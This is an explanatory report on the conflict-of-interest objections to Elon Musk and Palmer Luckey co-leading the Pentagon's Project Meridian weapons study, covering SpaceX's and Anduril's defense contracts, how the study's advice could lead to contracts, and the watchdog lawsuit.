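# Conflict-of-interest concerns over Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey leading the Pentagon's Project Meridian

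## What Project Meridian is and who runs it

Project Meridian is a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the US military will need in future wars. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned it on 30 September 2026 and named three co-leads: Elon Musk, chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. Ethics experts and watchdog groups object that SpaceX and Anduril, which both hold large Pentagon contracts, could profit from the study's recommendations. They have also asked what legal status Musk and Luckey have while working on it, and three of the groups are suing to halt the study.

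The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense. The administration also calls it the Department of War, so many official documents from 2026 refer to Hegseth as Secretary of War.

### The speech at Quantico

Hegseth announced the study in his "State of the Force" address at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. His audience was junior officers and non-commissioned officers, in the grades the Army calls captain and staff sergeant. He had spoken to the generals there a year earlier. According to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), which draws on the Pentagon's press release, Meridian was one of six initiatives. The others were a command for autonomous warfare, officer-training programs at five colleges, a program to give military bases their own power and reserves, a very large new base, and an office of religious affairs.

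The new command is the most relevant of these to Meridian. Edwards (2026) reports in *Hegseth Unveils Project Meridian & 5 Other DOW Initiatives* that the Autonomous Warfare Command will oversee unmanned and autonomous warfare for all the services, with its own budget and authority to buy equipment. Hegseth wants it in place by 1 October 2027, about eight months after Meridian's findings are due. If the study recommends more autonomous weapons, the Pentagon should soon afterwards have a new organization with the money and authority to buy them.

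Hegseth presented the study as a search for military capabilities. In a speech, he said it "is not about developing new strategies or new policies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*) and would focus on "discovering, developing and fielding" the weapons that later generations will need (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*). This focus makes the co-leads' businesses more relevant than they would be to a paper on doctrine. A list of needed capabilities is much closer to a purchase than a strategy is, since a strategy can leave open who supplies the weapons. For some kinds of equipment, only a handful of companies could fill the order.

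### What the memo asks for

On the day of the speech, Hegseth also sent the Pentagon's leadership a memo, which the department posted online as "Commissioning of Project Meridian". CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, quotes the memo at length. The three plaintiffs are watchdog groups: Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen, and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

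Hegseth's memo directs the project to study the battlefields of the future, identify the weapons and technologies that troops will need to dominate there, and propose practical ways to start developing, testing and fielding them. The stated aim is "overmatch for the 21st century and beyond", where overmatch is the military's word for a decisive advantage over an opponent. Edwards adds that the team will look for gaps in critical capabilities, and that its proposals should support the government's 2026 National Security Science and Technology Strategy.

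The tasks build on one another. A forecast of how wars will go determines which gaps look serious, and the gaps determine which weapons seem worth paying for. Someone who wanted to favor a product could therefore do so without naming it in the final recommendations, because a forecast in which that kind of product is decisive would already make it seem worth buying. Someone with no wish to favor a product could have the same effect if they believe in the technology their own company builds.

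The study is very broad. Stanciuc quotes the Pentagon's description of it as running "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier" (cislunar space is the region between the Earth and the Moon). Hegseth listed artificial intelligence, autonomy, directed energy (weapons such as lasers), robotics and biotechnology as the fields that will change how wars are fought. He also told the Joint Staff, which serves the country's senior military officers, and every service branch to be ready to connect their own research on future warfare to the project. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO argue that a remit this broad touches how the Pentagon spends its whole budget, which they put at $1.5 trillion. The advice could in principle affect all of that money, but the total is little guide to how much it will actually shift.

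The findings are due to Hegseth by 28 January 2027, 120 days after the memo. The Pentagon plans to publish an unclassified report and keep an annex classified. Some secrecy is normal in a study of future weapons, but it limits what outsiders can check. If the public report describes a general need, such as cheaper interceptors, and the annex discusses particular systems, few people could read the passages most useful for judging whether a co-lead's company stood to gain.

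Meridian makes recommendations, and Hegseth and his officials will decide what to do with them. Any contracts would come later, through the Pentagon's purchasing process. This limits the co-leads' influence over spending, though how much depends on how closely the Pentagon follows the recommendations.

### Who answers to whom

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is responsible for the project under Hegseth. His formal title is Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Hegseth told him to commission the project through a partner organization. In its release, the Pentagon describes Michael as a facilitator of the study, which understates his role, since he arranges the work and represents the department in it.

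Michael, who oversees the study, also runs offices that might well act on its results. In written testimony to a House Armed Services subcommittee in May 2026, Michael (2026) explained that Hegseth had placed two more offices under him as chief technology officer: the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the office responsible for the Pentagon's data and artificial intelligence. Owen West, who directs the Defense Innovation Unit, was also appointed in the Quantico speech as one of two leaders of the effort to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command.

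Demarest recalls Michael telling reporters in December 2025 that he hoped to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs" flourish. (Palantir is a data-analysis company with large defense contracts.) The remark shows admiration for two of the companies now at issue. But five more companies like Anduril would compete with it, so the remark is weak evidence that Michael would want the study to favor the existing companies.

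The partner organization, which Hegseth did not name in the memo, was MITRE, a nonprofit that runs several federally funded research and development centers. The government pays for such centers, and outside organizations run them under special rules meant to keep them independent. MITRE announced on 2 October that the Pentagon had commissioned it to lead Project Meridian, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), a case file on a website that tracks public disputes. The Pentagon said one of MITRE's centers would manage the study and write the final report.

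Hegseth's announcement put the three co-leads, Musk, Luckey and Gingrich, in charge of the study. A Pentagon spokesperson later told NPR that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations, and that it applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. These accounts could both be true if the co-leads set the direction while MITRE's staff do the research and drafting, but the official descriptions don't specify who decides when the co-leads and MITRE disagree. Much of the dispute depends on the answer. Private interests have less room to affect the result if MITRE's analysts can reject a co-lead's view, but MITRE's authorship matters much less if the co-leads choose the questions and approve the conclusions.

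### The three co-leads

Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. Demarest calls SpaceX the country's "national-security launch backbone" because the government relies on its rockets to put military satellites into orbit. Musk previously worked for President Donald Trump's administration as the leading figure in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort that began in January 2025. He left that spring and then fell out with Trump very publicly. The two have reconciled, and Meridian is Musk's first official role advising the administration since the break.

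Luckey founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, which Facebook bought in 2014, and co-founded Anduril in 2017. Anduril supplies the military with jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and drones that fly alongside crewed fighter jets. Several of these products are in fields that Hegseth listed in the memo.

Gingrich, a Republican from Georgia, was Speaker of the House from 1995 to 1999. Objections to Project Meridian have centered on the other two co-leads, Musk and Luckey, because they lead and own stakes in companies that sell to the Pentagon.

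### The panel and its meetings

In the memo, Hegseth described a wider group of technologists, business leaders, policy makers and national security experts working with the co-leads. Defense contractors, technology executives, investors and industry representatives dominate the panel, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO say that members besides Musk and Luckey have a direct financial stake in the findings or are "dedicated to aggressive military action", and that nobody on the panel represents concerns about the risks and costs of relying on artificial intelligence in war. The three groups are plaintiffs, and they made these claims in a document written to help win their case.

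The group first met on 30 September, the day of the announcement and before MITRE had publicly confirmed its role. It had met at least twice by the time the lawsuit was filed on 2 November, according to the complaint. The meetings were closed to the public, and by mid-November the project had released no records of them, POGO reported. The lawsuit asks a court to decide whether the panel is legally a federal advisory committee, which determines whether the project had to release the records.

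### What a conflict of interest is

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could bias, or appear to bias, the advice they give or the decisions they make on the public's behalf. The term describes the person's position rather than their conduct, so someone can have a serious conflict while giving entirely honest advice.

An actual conflict exists when a person has a real stake in a matter they are handling. Suppose a city engineer sits on the committee that will choose who builds a bridge, and owns shares in a construction company that has bid for the job. The engineer has a conflict from the first meeting, whichever way the vote goes. The usual remedies are selling the shares or recusal, which means staying out of the decision.

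An appearance of conflict is weaker. It arises when a person has no direct stake, but a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would still doubt their impartiality. For example, the engineer might own no part of the construction company but have left it the year before. Public bodies take appearances seriously because citizens usually cannot see how a decision was reached and have to judge it partly by who took part.

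The engineer commits misconduct by voting when the law forbids it, hiding the shares, or steering the contract to the company. Proving misconduct requires evidence of what the engineer did, and owning the shares is not enough on its own.

The case against Project Meridian has so far been about conflicts of interest. In their filing, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO object to Musk's and Luckey's position, citing their "substantial financial interests in the outcome" of the recommendations. The groups are suing the Pentagon, Hegseth and Michael, but not Musk or Luckey. Some of the groups' public statements go further. In November, Rob Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, spoke of "self-dealing" and said that the members "will predictably recommend" more spending on weapons they make. The study has published no recommendations, so nobody outside it can yet check that forecast or compare its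 advice with what a disinterested panel might have said.

The plaintiffs also complain that the panel is lopsided, which is a separate problem from conflicts of interest. A member who favors autonomous weapons out of conviction and has no money in them has no conflict of interest, but a panel made up entirely of such people would still be lopsided. The law on advisory committees has a separate requirement of balanced membership. Members can resolve a conflict of interest by selling shares or stepping aside, while fixing a lopsided panel requires adding people who disagree.

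### Timeline

- **Spring 2025:** Musk leaves DOGE and then breaks publicly with Trump. They later reconcile.
- **30 September 2026:** Hegseth announces Project Meridian at Quantico and issues the commissioning memo. The group holds its first meeting.
- **2 October 2026:** MITRE announces its role in the study.
- **8 October 2026:** The news site The Intercept publishes an article by Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, on the lack of oversight and the conflicts of interest that the project invites.
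- **2 November 2026:** CREW, Public Citizen and POGO sue in federal court in Washington.
- **16 November 2026:** The three groups ask the court to halt the study and to order the Pentagon to preserve its records. At this point 47 of the 120 days have passed.

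## How the study could benefit SpaceX and Anduril

Musk and Luckey have a stake in Project Meridian if its recommendations could change what their companies earn. SpaceX and Anduril already sell the Pentagon many of the things the study covers, including satellites, autonomous aircraft and artificial intelligence. News coverage has put SpaceX's defense contracts at over $8 billion in 2026 and Anduril's at about $25 billion. These totals are not directly comparable, because SpaceX's consists mostly of priced work due by 2028, while most of Anduril's is a contract ceiling, the most the government may spend over a period of up to ten years.

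### What SpaceX sells

*Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build* (Tiarsmith, 2026) puts SpaceX's defense contracts for 2026 at $8 billion. This figure probably reflects the Space Force's purchases between May and July, when it bought two sets of satellites and a batch of launches from the company for a total of $8.05 billion.

One set of satellites, priced at $2.29 billion, is for the Space Data Network Backbone, a low-orbit network that will carry military communications around the world. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in May that SpaceX is basing it on Starshield, the military version of its Starlink internet satellites. According to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Advances Space Data Network Backbone for Global Warfighter Connectivity*, the price is fixed and SpaceX must deliver a working prototype by the end of 2027. Because the price is fixed,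 SpaceX keeps any savings and pays for any overrun.

The other set of satellites, at $4.16 billion, will track aircraft and missiles from orbit, a job that ground radars and aircraft have traditionally done. SpaceX is due to field these satellites by 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Gives SpaceX $4.2B for Satellites to Track Airborne Targets*.

The Next Web counts both satellite awards as part of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's $185 billion missile-defense program. By its count, SpaceX's $6.45 billion is more than the program's other contractors have received combined. That comparison can only cover public awards. The Space Force also chose other companies for the aircraft-tracking program but is keeping their names and contract values secret, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Space Force Awards SpaceX $4.16 Billion for Space-Based Airborne Target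 Tracking Constellation*.

On 28 July the Space Force signed three orders, worth $1.6 billion in total, for 18 launches planned for 2027. They will carry satellites that track airborne objects and relay data. Follow the Grift's *Space Force launch order, July 2026 ($1.16 billion)* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks money going to Trump's associates, cites federal spending records showing that the government has obligated $1.155 billion on the largest order. Obligated money is legally committed, so this figure is firmer than a ceiling or an announced value.

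SpaceX also won a $739 million Space Force contract in January, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract*. Adding it brings the 2026 total to nearly $8.8 billion. *Trump and Musk* (2026), a report by Democracy Defenders Fund, an advocacy group critical of Musk, counts at least $10 billion, but it includes grants and contracts from the whole government to all of Musk's businesses over the 17 months since he left DOGE.

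The $8.05 billion does not include SpaceX's AI work. SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, effective 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. A few weeks before the merger, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok and Google's Gemini on all its classified and unclassified networks. Barrientos's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Quietly Starts Pentagon Drone Swarm Project* reports second-hand that SpaceX and xAI were also competing to write software that turns spoken commands into instructions for swarms of drones. If this is right, SpaceX has a direct interest in autonomous weapons as well as in the satellites that connect them.

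SpaceX's dependence on the Pentagon is harder to measure. Tiarsmith reports that SpaceX's revenue from businesses and governments more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.8 billion out of a total of $7.8 billion. The $1.8 billion includes sales to private customers, so the military's share of SpaceX's revenue could be well below a quarter.

### What Anduril sells

Most of Anduril's $25 billion comes from an enterprise contract worth up to $20 billion, which the Army awarded in March 2026. It lets government agencies order the company's products without negotiating a new contract each time. According to U.S. Army (2026), the contract replaced more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements.

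The first order came to $87 million, less than half of one percent of the contract's $20 billion ceiling. "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle," Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, told Breaking Defense (2026) after people congratulated the company on making $20 billion. Steckman has a commercial reason to play the number down, but the Army describes such contracts the same way. When it signed a similar one with Palantir in 2025, the U.S. Army said the $10 billion cap was the maximum potential value and did not commit the government to anything.

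Fortune (2026) describes the contract as running for five to ten years, and agencies can place orders through 2036, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Army Enterprise Contract with Anduril Positions Lattice as Core Platform*. If the government spent the full $20 billion evenly over ten years, Anduril would receive $2 billion a year. Some of that would replace purchases agencies were already making under the old arrangements, so even a fully used contract wouldn't bring in $20 billion of new business.

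Other awards must make up the remaining $5 billion or so. One is probably a major Air Force contract for Anduril's fighter-like drone, which *Anduril, Mach Win Key Military Drone Contracts* (Costelloe, 2026) reported in June. The $25 billion total may not include a $2.9 billion Navy deal that *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 7 October, a week after Hegseth named Luckey a co-lead. If it doesn't, the sum is now nearly $28 billion. The timing drew attention, but a deal of this size usually takes months to negotiate, so the study is very unlikely to have produced it.

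Anduril's Lattice software collects information from sensors and helps people direct drones and other weapons. The Army-run counter-drone task force chose Lattice as its command system with the $87 million order. Anduril's Anvil interceptor destroys small drones by ramming them at up to about 200 miles per hour, and its Barracuda cruise missiles can launch from planes, ships and helicopters. Both work with Lattice (DroneXL, 2026). Anduril also makes rocket motors, so it could earn money from other companies' missiles if the Pentagon decided to stock more of them.

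The table lists the main awards. Adding the figures across the two companies would be misleading because some are prices, some are orders and one is a ceiling.

| Award | Amount | What the amount means | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX: communications satellites | $2.29 billion | Fixed price | Prototype by end of 2027 | Space Systems Command |
| SpaceX: aircraft-tracking satellites | $4.16 billion | Announced value | In service by 2028 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
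| SpaceX: 18 launches | $1.6 billion | Orders, with $1.155 billion obligated on the largest | Launches planned for 2027 | Follow the Grift |
| Anduril: Army enterprise contract | $20 billion | Ceiling, with a first order of $87 million | Up to ten years | Breaking Defense |
| Anduril: submarine parts | $2.9 billion | Reported value | Announced October 2026 | Stanciuc |

### What Musk and Luckey own

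Musk controls SpaceX. According to investingLive (2026), the company's first filing showed that he held 12.3% of its Class A shares and 93.6% of its Class B shares before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale, enough to decide any shareholder vote.

Musk's share of SpaceX's value is smaller than his share of the votes, because most of his votes come from the Class B shares. Even so, each one percent of the company would be worth $17.5 billion at the $1.75 trillion valuation that Air & Space Forces Magazine expected SpaceX to seek.

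The 2026 defense contracts are worth only about half a percent of SpaceX's value. Investors also showed no clear sign of expecting a windfall from Musk's appointment. SpaceX's shares fell 1.85% the day after the announcement, though Tiarsmith found no evidence linking the two, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how a study will affect the company over several years.

Luckey's stake is harder to establish because Anduril is a private company and doesn't publish the kind of ownership filing that SpaceX had to make. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO describe both men as "leaders and stakeholders" of defense contractors, but that passage doesn't give the size of Luckey's holding. Anduril is mainly a weapons company, while SpaceX also has a very large civilian business. A shift in Pentagon spending could therefore affect Luckey's wealth proportionally more than Musk's, even if the dollar amounts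 were smaller.

### How advice could turn into profit

Most obviously, Musk or Luckey could recommend a kind of weapon that his company makes. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, NPR, 2026) reports that both companies could benefit from recommendations about autonomous weapons. Anduril would benefit directly because it sells such weapons and the software to run them.

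SpaceX could benefit less directly but more broadly. A recommendation to rely more on space could help the company without mentioning rockets, because SpaceX has a near-monopoly on US space launch and the Pentagon may well need its rockets even for satellites that a rival builds. The 2026 awards show how one need can lead to several purchases. The Space Force wanted to track aircraft and pass data from orbit, paid SpaceX $6.45 billion for satellites to do it, and then ordered $1.6 billion of launches for satellites with those jobs.

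The study could benefit SpaceX and Anduril even if Musk and Luckey act in good faith. Two weeks after the announcement, Terrill (2026) reported on Luckey's vision of future war in *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*. That vision suits Anduril, a young company that makes missiles and wants to take business from older manufacturers.

The study could benefit SpaceX and Anduril more if it focuses on the near future. Luckey has talked about wars in "2030, 2050, and 2100". Advice about 2100 can hardly favor a particular drone, because nobody knows who will be making drones then, but advice about 2030 would have to draw mostly on weapons that companies are already building. The memo asks for practical ways to start developing and fielding new weapons.

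SpaceX and Anduril could also benefit by learning the military's plans before their competitors do. The co-leads may hear which threats worry the services most, which research has disappointed them, and what they expect to need in five years. A company that knew this early could hire engineers, buy a supplier or build a prototype while its rivals waited for a public announcement. It could benefit even if Hegseth rejected all of the study's recommendations.

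Secrecy makes early knowledge more valuable. In the aircraft-tracking program, for example, outsiders do not know which other companies are competing with SpaceX, and Meridian's annex will be classified. Whether Musk or Luckey will learn anything their rivals cannot learn will depend on what the services share with them and on the study's safeguards. Like other large contractors, SpaceX and Anduril already learn a good deal about military needs from their contracts, so the added advantage is probably greatest in fields where a company has little business yet, such as biotechnology or underground warfare.

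The third route is access to the officials who make purchasing decisions. Emil Michael oversees both the project and the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the drone-swarm contest in which SpaceX and xAI reportedly competed. Regular meetings about future weapons would give Musk and Luckey chances to build trust with Michael and other officials, and to hear informally what those officials want.

But both companies had excellent access to Pentagon leaders before the study. In January Musk hosted Hegseth and, in Musk's words, "much of the senior leadership of the Pentagon" at SpaceX's Texas base and gave them a factory tour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. POGO's August 2025 investigation *Gold Rush* cites a CNN report that SpaceX, Anduril and Palantir had each pitched Hegseth directly on Golden Dome. It also cites reports that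 Musk had recommended Troy Meink to lead the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. Meink denied having any conflict of interest.

There is some evidence that Musk's position affected how officials treated SpaceX. Accountable.US (2025), a campaign group, quotes an anonymous Reuters source familiar with the Golden Dome talks who described an attitude that officials had to be "sensitive and deferential" to Musk. The source was describing a time when Musk had a government role and great influence over the administration, but the account is still relevant to Meridian because he is again advising the government that buys from SpaceX. The study probably adds less to the companies' access than it would for a small firm that has never met Hegseth, but it gives them an official reason for the contact and a standing as advisers that ordinary sellers don't have.

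### Following one recommendation to a contract

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that Meridian recommends buying several hundred more autonomous aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighter jets.

The co-leads have the most influence before the recommendation is written. They can argue that autonomous aircraft will decide future air battles, suggest how many the country needs, and describe what the aircraft should be able to do, though MITRE's analysts could disagree. Once the report reaches Hegseth, he can adopt the advice, change it or ignore it, and the co-leads' formal role ends unless he gives them another.

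If Hegseth agrees, the money has to go into a budget request. The Air Force would draft its part, Hegseth's office would reconcile it with the other services' requests, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would review it before the president sent it to Congress. By law, the president's budget for fiscal 2028 is due on 1 February 2027, only four days after the study's deadline. Presidents often send budgets late and can amend them, so some of the study's advice could still be included. Otherwise it would have to wait for the fiscal 2029 budget, which covers the year beginning in October 2028.

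The Pentagon's budget requests can grow very quickly when its leaders want something. The fiscal 2026 budget included $277 million for the communications network that SpaceX is now building. For fiscal 2027, the Space Force asked for $3.1 billion, about eleven times as much. A recommendation from a panel that Hegseth personally appointed would help supporters of autonomous aircraft argue for a similar increase, though the officials preparing the request would have to find the money.

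Some of those officials may have interests of their own. POGO found that Gregory Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer at OMB, had held between $100,001 and $250,000 in Anduril through a venture capital firm. OMB later told CNN that he had divested the stake. Because a company can have ties at several points in the process, checking only the co-leads would not remove every conflict.

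Congress then decides whether to fund the aircraft in full, cut the number, attach conditions or refuse. Funding can be uncertain, as it was for the aircraft-tracking satellites. The Space Force asked for $7 billion to buy them in fiscal 2027, but the money depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. When DefenseScoop (2026) reported this in May, the Space Force had already announced SpaceX's $4.16 billion award. An award can therefore come before Congress has approved the money for later purchases.

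The co-leads cannot vote in Congress, but their companies can lobby it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine AI defense contractors and their employees increased their campaign contributions to the members who control Pentagon matters by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. Members can also oppose the companies' interests. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican from North Dakota, said in October that the country was "putting too many eggs in one company's basket" in space, referring to SpaceX.

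With money available, the Air Force would write detailed requirements and invite companies to compete. Anduril would have an advantage, though not a certain win, because it already has an Air Force contract for a fighter-like drone. The wording of the requirements could strongly affect who wins. Costelloe also reported that another company, Mach Industries, had won a place developing a Navy attack drone that needs no runway. Mach's experience would count for more if the Air Force insisted on aircraft that could operate without runways, while Anduril's would count for more if it wanted something close to a fighter jet. Officials write these requirements, but they could take them from the study, so the co-leads' views might affect a competition they have no part in judging.

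The amount of competition for contracts also varies. The Space Force says it awarded the communications network competitively, and it plans further awards to other companies for the aircraft-tracking satellites. For the largest July launch order, federal records show only one offer, although several approved companies could have bid. Democracy Defenders Fund says some of SpaceX's Pentagon contracts were sole-source, meaning the government dealt with only one supplier. An agency that wanted software or equipment covered by Anduril's Army contract could simply place an order. A large new aircraft program would probably need its own contract, but the Lattice software to control the aircraft might not.

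Finally, a government contracting officer signs the award. The co-leads have no authority over this decision either. If Anduril won, it would start to earn money as it delivered aircraft, probably several years after the study ended. SpaceX might also earn money by selling satellite links to connect the aircraft or AI software to coordinate them.

Musk and Luckey could not use Meridian to award themselves contracts, because other people decide at every step after the recommendation. But those people would start from a list of needs that the two men had helped to write, and the men's companies would then lobby and bid. Any profit would be uncertain and late, but even a modest improvement in Anduril's chances of winning a program worth billions of dollars could be valuable.

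### The other members' business ties

Several other panel members come from companies with an interest in government spending. Safra Catz is from Oracle, a software and cloud-computing company. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Oracle as one of four suppliers to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Rick Smith is from Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras. Axon bought the counter-drone company Dedrone in 2024. Bob Smith is from Parsons, an engineering company and defense contractor.

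A study that favored AI could increase demand for Oracle's computing services, and one that stressed the threat from small drones could help Axon. These ties raise the same kind of question as Musk's and Luckey's, although Musk and Luckey have more say over the study's direction as co-leads. Some panel members are also rivals. Axon and Anduril both sell counter-drone technology, for instance, so Smith would have little reason to accept a recommendation that only Anduril could fulfill. But rivals can still agree that the Pentagon should spend more on their industry.

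It is not publicly known which members, if any, have no business ties to defense. The accusations by CREW, Public Citizen and POGO leave open the possibility that some have no money at stake. Unlike the other co-leads, Gingrich is not known to run a defense contractor, but that does not rule out investments or consulting clients in the industry, and only a financial disclosure could settle the matter.

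## What the ethics experts and watchdogs objected to

On 6 October 2026, six days after Hegseth's speech, McQue and Bowman reported for NPR on the ethics concerns about Musk's and Luckey's new roles. They spoke to Richard Painter, a government-ethics lawyer who used to work in the White House, and to unnamed current and former officials. The critics wanted the Pentagon to clarify the two men's roles, including their legal status, which determines the ethics laws they must follow.

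NPR also put questions to Anduril and to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's artificial intelligence business, and neither answered. Their silence is not evidence of wrongdoing, since companies often let the government speak for its projects. But their answers could have cleared up things outsiders cannot check, such as whether company staff are helping Musk and Luckey with the study.

Painter had given a similar warning in February 2025, when Musk was running DOGE. Painter told Defense One (2025) that Musk might face criminal prosecution if he did not recuse himself from decisions affecting his own finances. He doubted that any ethics lawyer was following Musk around to check, and added that "it is a criminal statute, so we better be careful." The warning applies to Meridian only if Musk is again some kind of government employee, because the recusal law Painter had in mind covers employees.

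### Other critics

Politico reported similar worries on 2 October. Nine current and former officials told its reporters that Musk and Luckey could use the study to steer more business to their own companies, according to Raw Story's *'Decay and oligarchy'* (2026), which summarizes the article. Some of the nine still worked for the government, so people inside government shared the campaign groups' concern. But readers cannot tell whether any of the former officials now work for a competitor of SpaceX or Anduril. Some of the nine may also have spoken to NPR.

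Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who used to run the Pentagon's assessments of harm to civilians, called the project a sign of "decay and oligarchy" in the government. He said of those responsible, "They're not even trying to hide it anymore." Bryant was criticizing the administration as a whole and did not accuse Musk or Luckey of any particular act.

Former defense officials and government contracting experts told Turse they expected waste, fraud and abuse from both Meridian and the Autonomous Warfare Command. Their warning is more convincing for the command because it will buy weapons itself. One former official questioned the competence of Hegseth's Pentagon, asking how it could plan for future wars when it had not planned for the current one with Iran. Another expected inertia and resistance inside the military to hold back both initiatives. If that official is right,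 Musk's and Luckey's companies have less to gain from the study than other critics fear.

Members of Congress objected to Musk's influence at the Pentagon well before Meridian. In an April 2025 letter to the department, House Oversight Democrats (2025) called his ability to enrich himself through DOGE "a textbook example of corruption at the taxpayers' expense." They wrote that his companies had benefited from Pentagon contracts, had been under investigation there and were seeking "vast amounts of new business", and they accused him of defying the recusal laws. That accusation concerned DOGE, where Musk could give orders that affected agencies and their staff, so it does not show that he has broken any law as a co-lead of Meridian.

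*Protect national security from conflicts of interest within defense industry*, an open letter on Resistbot, a service that forwards messages to elected officials, calls on Congress to examine Meridian's ethics requirements, financial disclosures, recusal procedures and safeguards. It had 1,283 signatures toward a goal of 2,000, a small number for a national petition. The request is more specific than most of the criticism, and Congress could act on it without first deciding whether anyone had done wrong.

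### Financial stake

Critics most often object that Musk and Luckey could profit from their own advice, citing their companies' large Pentagon contracts. In POGO's 2 November press release, *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee*, interim executive director Isabel Munilla objected to a panel "dominated by individuals that stand to profit from it." POGO also claims in the release that more than a dozen other members have substantial financial interests in the outcome, but it does not list those interests, so the claim is harder to check than the one about Musk and Luckey.

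For the most part this objection describes a risk. Donald Sherman, the president of CREW, spoke of "enormous potential conflicts of interest".

A defender could reply that weapons makers know the technology best, and that the Pentagon would plan badly without their knowledge of how fast a factory can produce missiles, what a satellite costs to launch and which promising ideas have failed in testing. Some of the critics agree, and the petition says the Pentagon "should certainly seek expertise from America's technology sector."

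Musk and Luckey's expertise is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker one for putting them in charge. The Pentagon could have called them as witnesses, asked them for written evidence or had them review the technical chapters, and left the conclusions to people without a financial stake. They know most about whether a weapon can be built. Whether the country needs it depends on threats, allies and what else the money could buy, and a manufacturer knows no more about those questions than many people without a stake.

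The study's breadth means its most general advice would do little to favor SpaceX or Anduril, but it also makes recusal difficult. A report covering everything from tunnels to the space near the Moon will help hundreds of companies, and either firm would get only a small part of the benefit from a general recommendation to invest in robotics. Recusal is difficult because the two firms have products in so many of the fields under study that Musk and Luckey would have to sit out much of the work. The petition asks Congress to ensure that participants cannot influence any recommendation from which they or their companies could benefit, which, taken literally, would exclude the two men from most of the study.

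Advisers also don't award contracts, which is the best answer to the strongest language, such as an observer's comment in Common Dreams' *'Best Minds'?* (2026) that a board of contractors "will decide the future of the US military." But most critics worry about influence over what the Pentagon wants to buy, which an adviser can have without awarding contracts. The financial objection therefore holds up well as a claim about risk. Showing that the advice was actually biased would require evidence from the study itself.

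### Political donations

Some critics were more concerned about why Hegseth chose these two executives. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, told The Guardian that bringing major industry figures into such positions "is not something new", but the "substantial financial support" that Musk and Luckey give the Republican Party felt different to him.

Raw Story's *Alarm as Hegseth gives mega MAGA donors a say* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, puts Musk's spending to help elect Trump in 2024 at about $250 million. Luckey has hosted or co-hosted fundraisers for Trump and several members of Congress, including Representative Ken Calvert, a California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee that drafts the defense spending bill. On 22 August, less than six weeks before the Quantico speech, Luckey and his wife co-hosted a $50,000-a-head event called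 "Keep the Senate". The invitation listed John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as a guest.

Glavin objected that when large donors receive an official role that could help their businesses, the public has reason to wonder whether the money helped them get it. He did not allege that anyone broke the law or that Hegseth gave the posts in return for donations. Sherman also connected donations to the role by calling Musk "the president's largest political benefactor."

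Hegseth might have picked the leaders of SpaceX and Anduril for their work on space and drones, whatever their politics. Musk's public break with Trump in 2025 also weakens the idea that the choice was simply a reward for loyalty. The donations probably matter more for what happens after the study. Luckey has raised money for a lawmaker with unusual power over the Pentagon's budget, and that relationship could help if Congress later has to fund the weapons the study recommends.

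### Undisclosed legal status

Some of NPR's sources asked what Musk and Luckey's legal status was. The Pentagon had called them leaders of the study without explaining whether they were government employees, people assisting MITRE, or private citizens giving their opinions.

Critics raising this objection are requesting information rather than alleging a violation. Nobody can say whether the men are complying with the ethics rules until the Pentagon makes clear which rules apply. During his DOGE work in 2025, Musk was a special government employee, a temporary hire who is subject to most federal ethics laws. Painter could therefore name the kind of law he might break, and the House Democrats could accuse him of breaking it. Meridian's critics have less basis for such claims, though their underlying worry is much the same.

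If neither Musk nor Luckey were a government employee, critics would probably worry more, because the ethics laws for employees would not bind them. Defenders could say that formal status matters little for an unpaid role in a four-month study that someone else manages, but that would be more persuasive if the role were minor. Hegseth announced Musk as a leader of the study, though Raw Story noted that it was unclear whether the project would give him anything close to the authority he had at DOGE.

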